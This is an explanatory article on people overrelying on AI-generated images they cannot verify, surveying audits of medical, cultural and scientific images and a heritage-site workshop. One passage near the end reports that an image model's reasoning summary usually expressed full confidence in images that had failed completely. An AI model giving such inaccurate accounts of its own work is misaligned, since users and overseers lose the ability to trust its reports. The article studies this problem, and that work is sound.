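# Overreliance on AI-generated images that users cannot verify

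## What does it mean to rely too much on a generated image?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models for jokes and birthday cards, but also for pictures meant to inform, such as a historical scene for a lesson or a street in a city they have never visited. Overreliance on such a picture means accepting or using it when it is wrong and a better-informed or more careful person would have rejected it. The problem is worst when users cannot check the picture because they know little about what it shows.

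*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 50 billion images from Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. The researchers also sorted a sample of conversations from early 2026 by purpose, without looking at any images. Alongside viral trends and product shots, they found groups of requests for medical illustrations, chemical structures and historical concepts. Many conversations gave no clue to who was asking. In those that did, the people requesting scientific and academic illustrations were mostly students and individual researchers, and students generally do not yet know the subject. The data do not show how many of the images were wrong or whether anyone checked them.

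### How a generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

A ten-word prompt leaves nearly everything about a picture unspecified, so the image generator has to fill in details such as the pitch of a roof or what is on a plate.

Those details come from training. Developers train a generator on a huge collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, and the model learns which visual patterns go with which words. A diffusion model, a common design, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Where the prompt doesn't specify a detail, the model fills it in from the learned patterns. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) describes this as reverting to correlations in the training data, and *A Friendly Face* (2023) as having to "fill in the blanks" with whatever cultural knowledge that data supplied. In *Back to the Communities*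 (2025), an evaluation of generators by members of different cultural communities, participants noticed that "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. That is fine as a picture of a breakfast and misleads only a user who wanted to know what breakfast looks like somewhere else.

Commercial products often rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave OpenAI's models the request "Generate an image of Vienna" thirty times per model. When the request goes through the language model GPT-4o, it first expands the request into a full paragraph, then passes that paragraph to the image model. In one session, the rewritten prompt named St. Stephen's Cathedral and the State Opera, although the user had asked for neither. The image showed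 the cathedral in front of the opera house, a view that doesn't exist in Vienna because the two buildings can't both be seen from that spot. Another model, GPT Image 1, worked without the rewriting step and made the cathedral the main landmark in 97% of its images.

Image models sometimes draw their default even when a user asks for something else. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three prompts for each scene, one that left an attribute open, one that named the stereotypical attribute and one that named its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled image when asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In scenes where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotypical attribute succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite 54%. Dai and colleagues chose their scenes because a default existed, so these figures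 show the effect of a strong default but not how common such defaults are. A user who asks for a woman and gets a man can see the mistake, but defaults presumably have the same effect on details such as the cut of a collar or the shape of a cooking pot, where most users would not notice a mistake.

Generated images are least reliable for rarely photographed subjects. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for a problem with unusual combinations, such as a dolphin with thorns. Ordinary dolphins are so common in the training data that they suppress the thorns, even when the model can draw each part separately. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) found that only about half of the images of rare classes from Stable Diffusion, an early open model, were identifiable as the right thing, even though many of those classes had thousands of training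 examples.

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana, to show how much detail a generator needs in a prompt. The name alone produced a picture of a bank, and the name plus "Ghana" produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt added that banku is a dumpling, and Ghanaian viewers said that it looked generic and had little to do with their cuisine.

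The first two pictures are so obviously wrong that anyone would throw them away. The third contains a knowledge-dependent error, which is visible only to someone who knows how the thing depicted really looks or works. (An artefact, by contrast, is a trace of the generation process, such as a distorted hand, that a viewer can often spot without special knowledge.) The better prompt produced a picture that is still wrong but looks plausible, which makes it more dangerous than the first two for a user who has never seen banku.

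Errors may not track rarity as closely as the banku story suggests. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's video model Sora 2 on 500 tourist attractions and found fairly even accuracy across regions and only a weak link between accuracy and an attraction's popularity. However, the study tested video rather than still images, and all 500 attractions came from a dataset of landmark photographs, so even the obscure ones are places that people photograph.

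Newer systems can also look things up. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* that GPT-Image-2, which they describe as having live search, scored almost as well on requests that need outside knowledge as on requests that don't. But search can return the wrong reference picture. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately confusing test from things that had just appeared in the news. Existing search systems built on frontier models found a correct reference picture for only about half of the prompts. A search for a football club's new kit, for instance, also turns up last season's, and a user who doesn't follow the club would be unlikely to notice if the generated image showed the old one.

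### Overreliance, appropriate reliance and automation bias

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, usually an unintended one, and separates it from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a teacher who distrusts AI pictures in general may still put one on a slide because it saves an hour. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting output that was correct.

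Appropriate reliance lies between relying too much and relying too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a two-part definition: people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and they act accordingly. Someone who accepts every picture from a very accurate generator does not meet this standard, even if most of the pictures are good, because they are not separating the good ones from the bad.

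All of these terms were developed for advice, such as a suggested diagnosis or a yes-or-no recommendation, and they fit images a little awkwardly. Such advice is either right or wrong, but a picture implies dozens of things, many of them unintended, and whether they count as claims depends on how the picture is used. The impossible view of Vienna is an error in a geography lesson but harmless on a party invitation.

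Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to discount contrary information or not seek it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two forms in the *International AI Safety Report*, drawing on settings such as aviation. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when an editor prints an image of a generic dumpling with the caption "banku". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Image generators easily lead to errors of omission because, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers train them to return an image every time, and they have no mechanism for signalling that they lack the knowledge to draw something faithfully. Users therefore can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that an image is accurate, as a pilot can with a cockpit alarm that sounds when something is wrong.

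Some researchers use "automation bias" and "overreliance" interchangeably, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explicitly does. The distinction is useful for images because automation bias is a tendency in a person and only one possible cause of overreliance. Another is not knowing what the subject looks like. A careful sceptic who has never seen banku can study an inaccurate picture of it for ten minutes and still accept it.

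The sceptic's mistake counts as overreliance even though the word suggests a fault and the sceptic did nothing careless. The definition requires only that a better-informed check would have caught the error. It leaves open whether this person could have made such a check, by asking a Ghanaian or looking up photographs, and whether the stakes justified the effort. Verification means checking an image in this way, against knowledge or a source independent of the generator. Urging suspicion may help a biased user who has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it, while a user without that knowledge will just reject more pictures, whether they are right or wrong.

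### Three failures, and two people who can commit them

People who worry about generated images often run three different failures together.

Relying too much on a generated image can involve three separate problems. The first is failing to realise that the image is AI-made, which can happen even when its content is entirely accurate. The second is accepting false content despite knowing where the image came from. The third is forming a false belief about the world. Either of the first two can lead to the third, but neither has to. For example, a designer may put an inaccurate picture of a place in a brochure without forming any belief about the place.

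The second failure is the main subject here, and a label saying "AI-generated" does not prevent it. *I Recall the Past* (2025) reports on a workshop where participants made the images themselves, so they knew the images were AI-generated. They were still more willing to accept images of heritage sites they did not know than of sites they knew, and the images more easily influenced their view of the unfamiliar sites.

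It also matters who is looking at the image. The person who writes the prompt knows that a machine made the picture, can ask for another, and has some idea which details they specified and which they left open, though a language model may have rewritten the prompt before the image was generated. This person faces what human-computer interaction researchers call the gulf of evaluation, which *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes as the work of understanding what the computer did and making sure it is correct.

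Someone who sees the picture later, in a textbook or a post, has none of these advantages. A pupil looking at a worksheet doesn't know what the teacher asked for, may not know that a generator was involved, and reasonably expects that the teacher checked the picture. If the teacher knew no more about the subject than the pupil does, that check never happened, yet the pupil still trusts the picture because it came from the teacher.

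### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much a viewer's knowledge matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an image has 20 checkable details, and each is wrong with probability 0.15. On average three details are wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.85^20, about 4%. A viewer knows the truth about a share *s* of such details, and notices an error in a detail they know with probability 0.8. For any one detail, the chance that it is wrong, that the viewer knows better and that the viewer notices is 0.15 × 0.8 × *s*. If the details are independent and the viewer never raises a false alarm, then

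chance of seeing nothing wrong = (1 − 0.15 × 0.8 × *s*)^20.

An expert might have *s* = 0.9, and an outsider, a person without lived knowledge of the place or culture depicted, might have *s* = 0.1. A faultless image always looks fine to both. So for each viewer, the share of fine-looking images that are faultless is 4% divided by that viewer's chance of seeing nothing wrong.

| | Expert | Outsider |
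|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing wrong | 10% | 79% |
| Image is faultless, given that it looks fine | 38% | 5% |
| Average number of wrong details left in an image that looks fine | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The outsider should have put the chance of a faultless picture at 4% before looking and 5% after finding no faults. The inspection was therefore almost useless as evidence, though it probably didn't feel that way.

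Looking more carefully does not help the outsider either. If both viewers notice every error they are equipped to notice, so that 0.8 becomes 1, the expert's 38% rises to about 70%, but the outsider's figure stays at about 5% because the outsider lacks the knowledge to recognize the errors.

An outsider can trust a better generator's images with more reason. If each detail is wrong only 2% of the time, 67% of all images are faultless, as are 69% of those that look fine to the outsider and 89% of those that look fine to the expert. The outsider who trusts an image that looks fine is now right more often than not, but mainly because the generator is usually right, since inspecting the image adds only two percentage points. A user who does not know how often the generator gets this kind of subject right is therefore still guessing.

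Some of the formula's assumptions are generous. Real errors cluster, so a generator that produces the wrong kind of dumpling also gets the texture, bowl and garnish wrong. At the same average error rate, clustering means more faultless images and more thoroughly bad ones. Knowledge clusters too, and a historian of armour may not know what the soldiers wore on their feet. The formula also excludes false alarms, but an outsider may well reject a correct picture because they expected bacon and eggs.

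## How often are generated images wrong in ways that only a knowledgeable viewer would see?

Nobody has measured a general error rate for generated images, and a single figure would mean little because a generator that draws a dog well may still get the nerves of the face wrong. Researchers have measured narrow subjects, usually by asking specialists to check images against a list of criteria. In several of these audits, most of the images failed. The audits also lag behind the technology, so the best-known figures are for models that their makers have since replaced.

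### Which flaws take knowledge to see

*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) sorts the flaws of generated images into five categories. It was written to help people recognise AI images, so it does not rank the categories by how much a viewer has to know. The right-hand column below is an inference from its examples.

| Category | Typical flaws | What a viewer needs to know |
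|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, merged bodies | What people look like |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, film-poster lighting | Nothing about the subject |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, merged stethoscope earpieces | How the object works |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | Everyday experience |
| Sociocultural | The wrong military uniform, historical inaccuracies | The culture or period |

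Most of the errors that only a knowledgeable viewer would see are in the sociocultural category, though some errors in that category, such as swimsuits at a funeral, are obvious to anyone. Functional errors also vary in how much knowledge they require, since nearly everyone knows that guitar strings should be tight but far fewer people could draw a stethoscope from memory. The anatomical category mostly covers hands, teeth and limbs. The scheme hardly covers the inside of the body, where a viewer needs medical training to spot errors.

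Viewers who lack the relevant knowledge can also mistake a real photograph for a generated one. The guide includes a real photograph of a Ukrainian soldier with blue tape around his arm. Ukrainian forces wear the tape to tell their own troops from Russian ones, but a viewer who doesn't know this may think it is a glitch.

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot generated images. They put 450 generated images and 149 real photographs on a public website and asked visitors which were which. They had made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and left out those that were obviously fake at first glance. In the main phase, in 2024, 37,568 people gave about 540,000 answers, some under random time limits as short as one second. Their answers were correct 76%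 of the time for generated images and 74% of the time for real ones.

The researchers then marked the flaws in 218 of the harder generated images, those misjudged in at least a fifth of answers. Accuracy barely differed between the three common categories, at 65.0% for images with anatomical flaws, 64.9% for stylistic and 64.1% for functional. Viewing time made more difference. Accuracy improved by 18% for functional flaws and by 11% for the other two when viewers had unlimited time instead of one second. Kamali and colleagues suggest that functional flaws often lie away from the main subject, and that noticing them takes a closer look and some familiarity with the object. They give the example of a tennis racket with loose strings, which most people can recognise as wrong once they look at it.

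The experiment provides almost no evidence about sociocultural flaws, the category that matters most here. The researchers noticed such flaws in only 12 of the 218 images, too few to calculate a detection rate. When visitors explained why they thought an image was AI-made, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 4% mentioned a sociocultural flaw. The count of 12 is best read as a minimum, because the researchers could mark a uniform as wrong, for example, only if they knew the right one. Still, such flaws may have been rare in this set, which consisted of pictures of people, many of them plain portraits.

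A deeper problem with using these results to study false content is that the website asked visitors to judge an image's origin, not its accuracy. A visitor who noticed a soldier's waxy skin could answer correctly and still believe that Ukrainian soldiers wear white shirts. Measuring how often the content is wrong requires someone who knows the subject to check it.

### What medical experts find

Most of these checks come from medicine, and *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 of them. In the most alarming, from 2024, Temsah and colleagues asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for 110 pictures of normal hearts and hearts with congenital defects, and 33 health professionals rated them. The raters judged 80.8% anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for medical education. The study collected 3,630 ratings, or 110 times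 33, so each professional apparently rated every picture, and the percentages probably count ratings rather than pictures.

A malformed heart is hard to draw, and OpenAI has released several newer image models since, so the 80.8% figure is a poor guide to what a user gets today. The audits' findings about where errors occur are more useful.

*A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Haider, Prabha et al., 2025) tested four models on drawing the human head layer by layer, from the surface through bones and muscles to vessels and nerves. Four reviewers, including doctors with anatomical expertise, scored the 736 images from 1 to 5 against two standard atlases, without knowing which model had made each image. Midjourney v6.0 drew the best bones, which scored 4.27 for looks but only 3.28 for anatomical detail. DALL-E 3 drew the best vessels and nerves,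 which scored 3.48 for looks and 2.78 for detail. The reviewers considered these images unfit for teaching because the vessels and nerves did not follow their true courses.

The same model, DALL-E 3, got the outside of the head almost exactly right on average, with a mean facial profile angle of 171.00 degrees against 170.96 in the atlas. An average can hide bad individual images, but the contrast with the nerve still matters. Everybody has seen enough faces to notice a badly proportioned one, but a person who has never studied a facial nerve has nothing to compare the picture with, and can't tell from the correct proportions around the nerve that it is wrong.

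Eye images from OpenAI's Sora Turbo follow a similar pattern. *Assessing the quality and educational applicability of AI-generated anterior segment images* reports that images of conditions with large, obvious signs, such as cataracts and drooping eyelids, scored well, while images of conditions that depend on fine detail, such as an iris torn from its root, scored lower. Ophthalmologists with different levels of experience rated the images, and Wang, Song and colleagues note that the senior ones were more critical. Audits with less expert raters will therefore tend to give a generator higher scores.

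Sometimes a generated image looks right overall but lacks the one feature the user asked for. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, researchers had GPT-4o prepare practical exam material for medical students. When they requested a chest X-ray showing pneumonia in the lower right lung, it produced an image that resembled a chest X-ray but lacked the cloudy patch that would indicate pneumonia there. Its ECGs for a heart attack were also wrong, even after a second prompt listed the leads in which the abnormality should appear. A student revising without a clinically trained teacher to reject this material might memorise it.

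In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, the anatomists Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) argue that general-purpose generators make such errors because they learn how pictures of anatomy look but have no model of how the parts fit together in three dimensions or what they do. A generator may draw a blood vessel that ends nowhere because the line still looks plausible. The anatomists do not expect more textbook pictures to solve the problem, because those pictures are also flat. The article is an opinion piece with no new measurements, but its explanation fits Haider and colleagues' findings well.

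Audits published in 2026 still find many errors. Wang, Song and colleagues describe one in which a radiologist and two anatomists rated 12 images of the heart, kidney and brain from Copilot, Microsoft Designer, Gemini and Freepik. Gemini performed best on complicated structures, but accuracy fell as the structures became more complicated. The sample was very small. Another audit, of six generators, found large differences between models and between parts of the body.

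Wang, Song and colleagues reject averaging these results into one medical error rate because the studies differ in subject, prompts, model versions and scoring. Raters also don't always agree on what counts as an error. Haider and colleagues' reviewers gave very similar scores, but agreement between raters was limited in another study, which classified errors in 240 realistic images of people.

### Would an image search do any better?

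A high error rate in generated images matters less if the alternative is just as bad. A student who doesn't generate a picture of an artery will probably search for one. In 2020, Wink, Telfer and Pascoe searched Google Images for 39 structures and concepts that medical students learn and saved the first ten results for each (*Google Images Search Results as a Resource in the Anatomy Laboratory*, 2022). Of the 390 pictures, 363 were relevant, meaning that they showed the right structure in a human body. All three researchers examined these and found errors in 24, or 6.6%. Fifteen misrepresented a structure's shape, position or connections, and the other nine had wrong labels.

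Comparing 6.6% with 80.8% exaggerates the advantage of searching. Wink and colleagues did not count omissions, anatomical variants or minor misspellings as errors, and they searched for standard structures rather than malformed hearts. Google's ranking had already favoured authoritative websites. Wink and colleagues also excluded irrelevant pictures before checking accuracy, whereas a generated heart that looks nothing like a heart is still counted. Counting the 25 irrelevant results as failures would raise the search figure to about 13%.

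These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. In two studies from Wang, Song and colleagues' review, reviewers scored human and AI drawings of the same eye operations. For corneal transplants, the human drawings received 97.1% of the available points, while those by DALL-E 3 and a specialised medical illustration tool received 29.2% and 37.5%. For laser eye surgery, the human drawings received 95.6%, and those by the same two generators received 32.8% and 38.9% respectively. Both generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may well have narrowed.

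Image searches also return many poor pictures. In Wink and colleagues' sample, only 43% of the relevant pictures were good enough to help a student find the structure in a donated body. But a search result comes with a web page, so the student can see whether the picture is from a medical school or a stock photo site, while a newly generated picture has no source to check.

### Braille that nobody can read

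Cultural objects are harder to audit than arteries because most of them have no standard atlas. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who use the objects what makes a picture of them acceptable. They held workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at (or listened to descriptions of) generated images and real photographs of six objects. The researchers turned the points of agreement into yes-or-no checklists.

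Five models then each produced ten images of each object, 300 in total. The researcher who had led the workshops on an object scored its images, and an image passed only if it met every criterion. Only 44 passed. The pass rate was 40% for guide canes, 18% for a board game called pallanguzhi, 12% for the white and gold Kasavu saree, 10% for a drum called the mridangam and 8% for braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading braille notes. No image of a Chundan Vallam, Kerala's long racing snake boat, passed.

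The individual criteria are more informative than the totals. For three of the objects, the table lists some criteria that most images met and some that most failed, with the share of images that met each.

| Object | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Shaped like a thin rectangular box (90%); shows some braille (76%) | Has a suitable keyboard (34%); braille dots form valid cells (10%) |
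| Kasavu saree | No heavy embellishment (88%); off-white with a woven gold border (86%) | Crisp cotton throughout (38%); pleats and drape clearly visible (24%) |
| Chundan Vallam | One person standing at the bow or centre (98%); rowers in matching dress (94%) | Does not resemble a passenger boat (38%); stern ends in a straight, slightly raised point (2%) |

Someone who had read a one-line description of a Kasavu saree would look for off-white cloth and a gold border, and would usually find both. The models mostly failed on details that such a description leaves out. Braille is the clearest case. A valid cell has two columns of dots in three or four rows, and nine images in ten broke that rule. To a sighted person who doesn't read braille, the result is a device covered in convincing little bumps. (GPT-4o, which the researchers tried out as an automatic judge, did not do much better and accepted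 the braille in 66% of the images.)

Some of the failures are not factual errors. The checklists measure what the researchers call cultural appropriateness, which includes how people want others to see them as well as what is accurate. Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop images. Some criteria concern the picture more than the object, such as whether the saree's drape is clearly visible. But the scoring was lenient in one respect, since a boat's stern passed if the image cropped it out.

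The knowledge in the checklists was partly transferable. A second researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, scored the same images from the written criteria alone. For five of the six objects, the two researchers agreed on the final verdict for at least 88% of the images. This is weak evidence of transfer, because when nearly every image fails, two people can agree by failing nearly everything. For the sixth object, guide canes, 40% of images passed, and the researchers agreed on only 64%. A criterion such as "no heavy embellishments" is hard to apply without having heard saree wearers explain how much is too much.

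### Are errors becoming rarer, or just harder to see?

In Johnson and colleagues' study, GPT Image-1, the most recent of the five models, passed the full checklist in 29 of its 60 images (48%). The other four models together passed in 15 of 240 (6%), even though the researchers gave three of them longer, more descriptive prompts. With only ten images per object, the score for any one object is rough, but the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

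The newer model, GPT Image-1, also failed in different ways from older models, which got many things wrong at once. Some of DALL-E 3's braille notetakers were laptops, and none of its mridangams had the black circular patches on the drumheads that give the instrument its tone. GPT Image-1 drew many of the mridangam's characteristic features correctly but sometimes added decorative patterns that don't belong on one. Six of its ten braille notetakers failed, all with invalid braille. Its sarees had the right colour and material but sometimes didn't show the pleats and drape properly.

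This is progress in every respect for a user who knows the subject. A user who doesn't gains less, because plausible errors replace obvious ones, as with the banku pictures. Most people would reject an image of a laptop, but only a braille reader is likely to notice that the dots are meaningless.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests several models newer than GPT Image-1 on scientific illustration, where mistakes are easy to miss. The researchers took 1,300 figures from natural-science journals, had experts with doctorates write prompts for them, and broke each figure into small elements: objects, labels, layout, and relations such as which thing acts on which. An AI model then checked which elements appeared in each generated version. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 0.89 for the layout the prompt asked for, 0.81 for objects, 0.57 for relations, and 0.39 for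 text, where a label had to match exactly. Google's Nano Banana Pro came second overall on following the prompt and showed the same pattern.

The benchmark also includes GPT Image 1.5, which makes it possible to see what changed from one OpenAI model to the next.

| Score (0 to 1, higher is better) | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested layout | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Requested objects | 0.79 | 0.81 |
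| Requested relations | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Requested text | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Share of objects drawn that the prompt or original figure supports | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement was in layout, which any reader can judge. The relations, which take some scientific knowledge to check, improved only slightly. The share of objects with no basis in either the prompt or the original figure rose from about 14% to 23%. Some of these objects may be correct, since even an accurately drawn molecule would count against the model if the original artist had left it out. But a non-specialist would struggle to tell a harmless addition from a false one. The scores come mainly from an AI judge, although the researchers found that it agreed strongly with human judges.

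Web search might help with the objects that Johnson and colleagues chose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web live and turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched" image. Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* describes a similar use of pictures from the web. A model that properly used a photograph of a snake boat could get the shape of the stern right. Search seems less likely to help with braille, because the model has to produce new text in a working script rather than copy an appearance.

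There is still little independent evidence on how much search helps, and search can fetch the wrong reference picture. The list of medical audits in Wang, Song and colleagues' review includes neither GPT Image 2 nor any Nano Banana model. Experts have begun to examine Nano Banana's medical scans in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), rating each scan's clinical plausibility from 1 to 5. The top score means the scan is plausible and indistinguishable from a real one, but a scan can look entirely real and still show the wrong disease, like GPT-4o's X-ray without pneumonia.

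Users also can't assume they are getting a product's most careful version. When ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out, only paying subscribers could get extended outputs with thinking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. Google's *Nano Banana 2* recommends the Pro model for tasks "requiring maximum factual accuracy" and Nano Banana 2 for rapid generation. A user who doesn't realise a picture could be wrong has little reason to pick the slower option.

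Users cannot rely on a model's reasoning about its own image to warn them of errors. Nano Banana Pro's summary of its reasoning usually ends with a check of the image against the prompt. *Banana100* (2026) found that this check occasionally caught a mismatch and led to a second attempt. More often, the summary expressed full confidence in the image, even when the image had failed completely.

The number of generated images keeps growing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reported that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week. At that volume, even a much lower error rate would leave many wrong images in circulation.

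### What users notice by themselves

Users' complaints are a possible alternative to expert audits, which are slow and expensive. In *Characterizing the Flaws of Image-Based AI-Generated Content*, Vasir and Huh-Yoo (2025) analysed 482 Reddit posts about flaws that people had found while using AI tools. They sorted the flaws into four themes: logical fallacy, AI surrealism, misinformation and cultural bias. The last two show that users sometimes notice false or skewed content as well as visual errors such as malformed hands.

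Vasir and Huh-Yoo's collection of posts can include a flaw only if someone noticed it and cared enough to post about it. If the users in Johnson and colleagues' study had been sighted people making a poster about accessibility, they might have shared the flawed laptops on Reddit as a joke, but they would have put the devices with meaningless braille on the poster. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how common such errors are. If nobody complains about a subject, the generator may draw it well, or the people asking for it may not know enough to see the errors. The posts are still a reasonable source for describing the kinds of flaws that people report, which was Vasir and Huh-Yoo's aim.

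Audits tend to overstate how often everyday images are wrong. Their designers chose subjects such as malformed hearts, facial nerves and snake boats partly because they expected errors, and most people's requests are easier. An 80% failure rate on congenital heart defects is little help in estimating how often a picture of a Roman soldier for a school worksheet has the wrong sandals.

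## Do people accept more when they generate images of places they do not know?

People probably do accept more when they generate images of places they don't know, but the evidence comes mostly from one workshop with 20 people. *I Recall the Past*, by Zhiting He and colleagues, appears to be the only study in which the same people generated images of a place they knew and a place they didn't. Participants were more willing to accept the images of the unfamiliar place. The reason is much harder to determine, because people who don't know a place are less able to spot errors in a picture of it and usually also care less about its accuracy.

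### Twenty people, two heritage sites each

Visitors to heritage sites mostly come across official information. The researchers wanted to know whether an image generator could help local people tell their own, unofficial stories, and did not set out to study overreliance. They asked 20 participants in China to make pictures with Stable Diffusion. Each participant depicted a heritage site they knew and, for comparison, one of ten sites in Hong Kong that they did not know.

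Since everyone did both tasks, the comparison doesn't depend on one group being fussier than another. The researchers also counterbalanced the order, so some participants began with the familiar site and others with the unfamiliar one. Otherwise, the effects of practice or tiredness in the second task could have been mistaken for an effect of familiarity. They interviewed each participant after each task.

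The participants looked at about three photographs of the unfamiliar site before they began. Someone making a quick picture for a slide may not look at any, so the workshop's results could understate how much such a person would accept.

Participants behaved slightly differently on the familiar and unfamiliar sites. Four made substantial revisions when they worked on the familiar site, and one did on the unfamiliar site. Three made about twice as many images of the familiar site as of the unfamiliar one.

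The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. For a rough test, we can assume that the four and the one are five different people and that familiarity has no effect, so each of the five was equally likely to stand out on either site. A split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would then occur 37.5% of the time. Most of the 20 participants did not stand out on either site. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends more on what the researchers learned about individual participants.

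### The fruit market and the cyberpunk city

One participant generated images of a Hong Kong fruit market and did not notice that the rooftop signs on the real market were missing from the generated image. The participant also mistook the market for a run-down urban village, the Chinese term for an old village absorbed by a growing city. The market is a busy hub for imported fruit.

The generated image leaves out the signs on the market's roof. Only someone who knows the market is likely to notice this error, since a roof without signs looks normal. The participant also mistook the market for an urban village. That mistake could have come from the photographs, the generated image or the participant's general idea of what old, low buildings in a Chinese city usually are. Whatever its source, someone who thinks they are looking at a decaying neighbourhood has no reason to expect traders' signs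 above it.

The case also suggests that people who do not know a place write worse prompts for it. A person who knew the market could have asked for the signs, the traders and the crates of fruit. A person who thinks it is an urban village will ask for something else, or leave those details for the model to fill in. The outsider then gets a picture with more errors and is less likely to notice them. In the worked example earlier, the expert and the outsider inspected equally faulty pictures. If they had written their own prompts, the outsider would probably have done even worse.

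Another participant came to the task with a stereotype of Hong Kong as "cyberpunk", and the generator illustrated it. Cyberpunk is a style of science fiction full of neon signs, crowded towers and wet streets at night, and films and games have associated it with Hong Kong for decades.

A user in this position is unlikely to find fault with the image, because people naturally compare a picture with what they expect, and the user's expectations went into this one. Advice to be suspicious of AI wouldn't help much, since the doubtful idea came from the user. If the user wanted a fantasy, there is nothing to correct, but it is a problem if they or a later viewer treat the picture as showing what the site is like. One participant said that an image had changed her impression of a place.

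### Why fewer revisions may not mean more missed errors

The number of revisions is only a rough proxy for the errors that participants missed, which nobody counted. A person revises a picture only if they notice a problem, care enough to fix it and expect another attempt to be better.

Counting revisions can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every picture contains ten errors. For the familiar site, a participant notices eight and tries to fix half of them, making four revisions. For the unfamiliar site, the same participant makes only one revision. They may have noticed only two errors and again tried to fix half, or they may have noticed eight but made the effort to fix only one. Both explanations produce the same counts, but only the first involves a lack of knowledge.

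The second explanation is quite plausible here. Participants had memories of the familiar sites, and a person trying to recreate a remembered street has a clear goal and a strong reason to reject pictures that miss it. The Hong Kong site was there for comparison, so even a participant who could see a picture's faults might have decided it was good enough for a workshop.

The two tasks also involved different places. All the unfamiliar sites were in Hong Kong, and image generators draw some cities better than others. ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI’s Imagination* mentions earlier work in which AI images matched people's perceptions of Brussels and Amsterdam better than those of Tokyo and Seoul. If Stable Diffusion drew the Hong Kong sites better than the familiar ones, participants had less to revise. At least one Hong Kong picture, of the fruit market, had faults worth revising,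 but this one example doesn't show how good the Hong Kong pictures were on average.

The researchers also translated the participants' prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Insiders tend to ask for specific things by their local names, which are the details most easily lost in translation. Some of the extra work on familiar sites may have gone into getting a request across, which an outsider with a vaguer request would not have had to do.

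Stable Diffusion is also an old model. Current generators make fewer obvious errors, so insiders might revise less when using them. That would shrink the gap in revisions, but not necessarily the gap in missed errors.

These other explanations don't fully account for the fruit market example. Lack of interest might make someone ignore a missing sign, but it doesn't by itself explain why an import hub became an urban village. Not knowing the place clearly played some part for that participant, but it is unclear how much of the overall difference it explains.

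### More attempts help only a user who can choose

The three participants who made twice as many images of their familiar site had more to choose from. A larger choice helps only people who can tell good images from bad ones, as some figures from architecture show.

*Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five generators on architectural styles, elements and building types. Each generator made a set of four images for each of 30 prompts, for a total of 600 images. About 42% of the images were accurate, and no generator did better than 52%. All four images were accurate in slightly under 31% of the sets.

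If the errors had been independent, only about 3% of sets would have had four correct images (0.42^4). So the images in a set tend to be right or wrong together. A student who gets four pictures with the same wrong feature may take their agreement as confirmation, even though all four come from the same model and reflect the same gap in what it learned.

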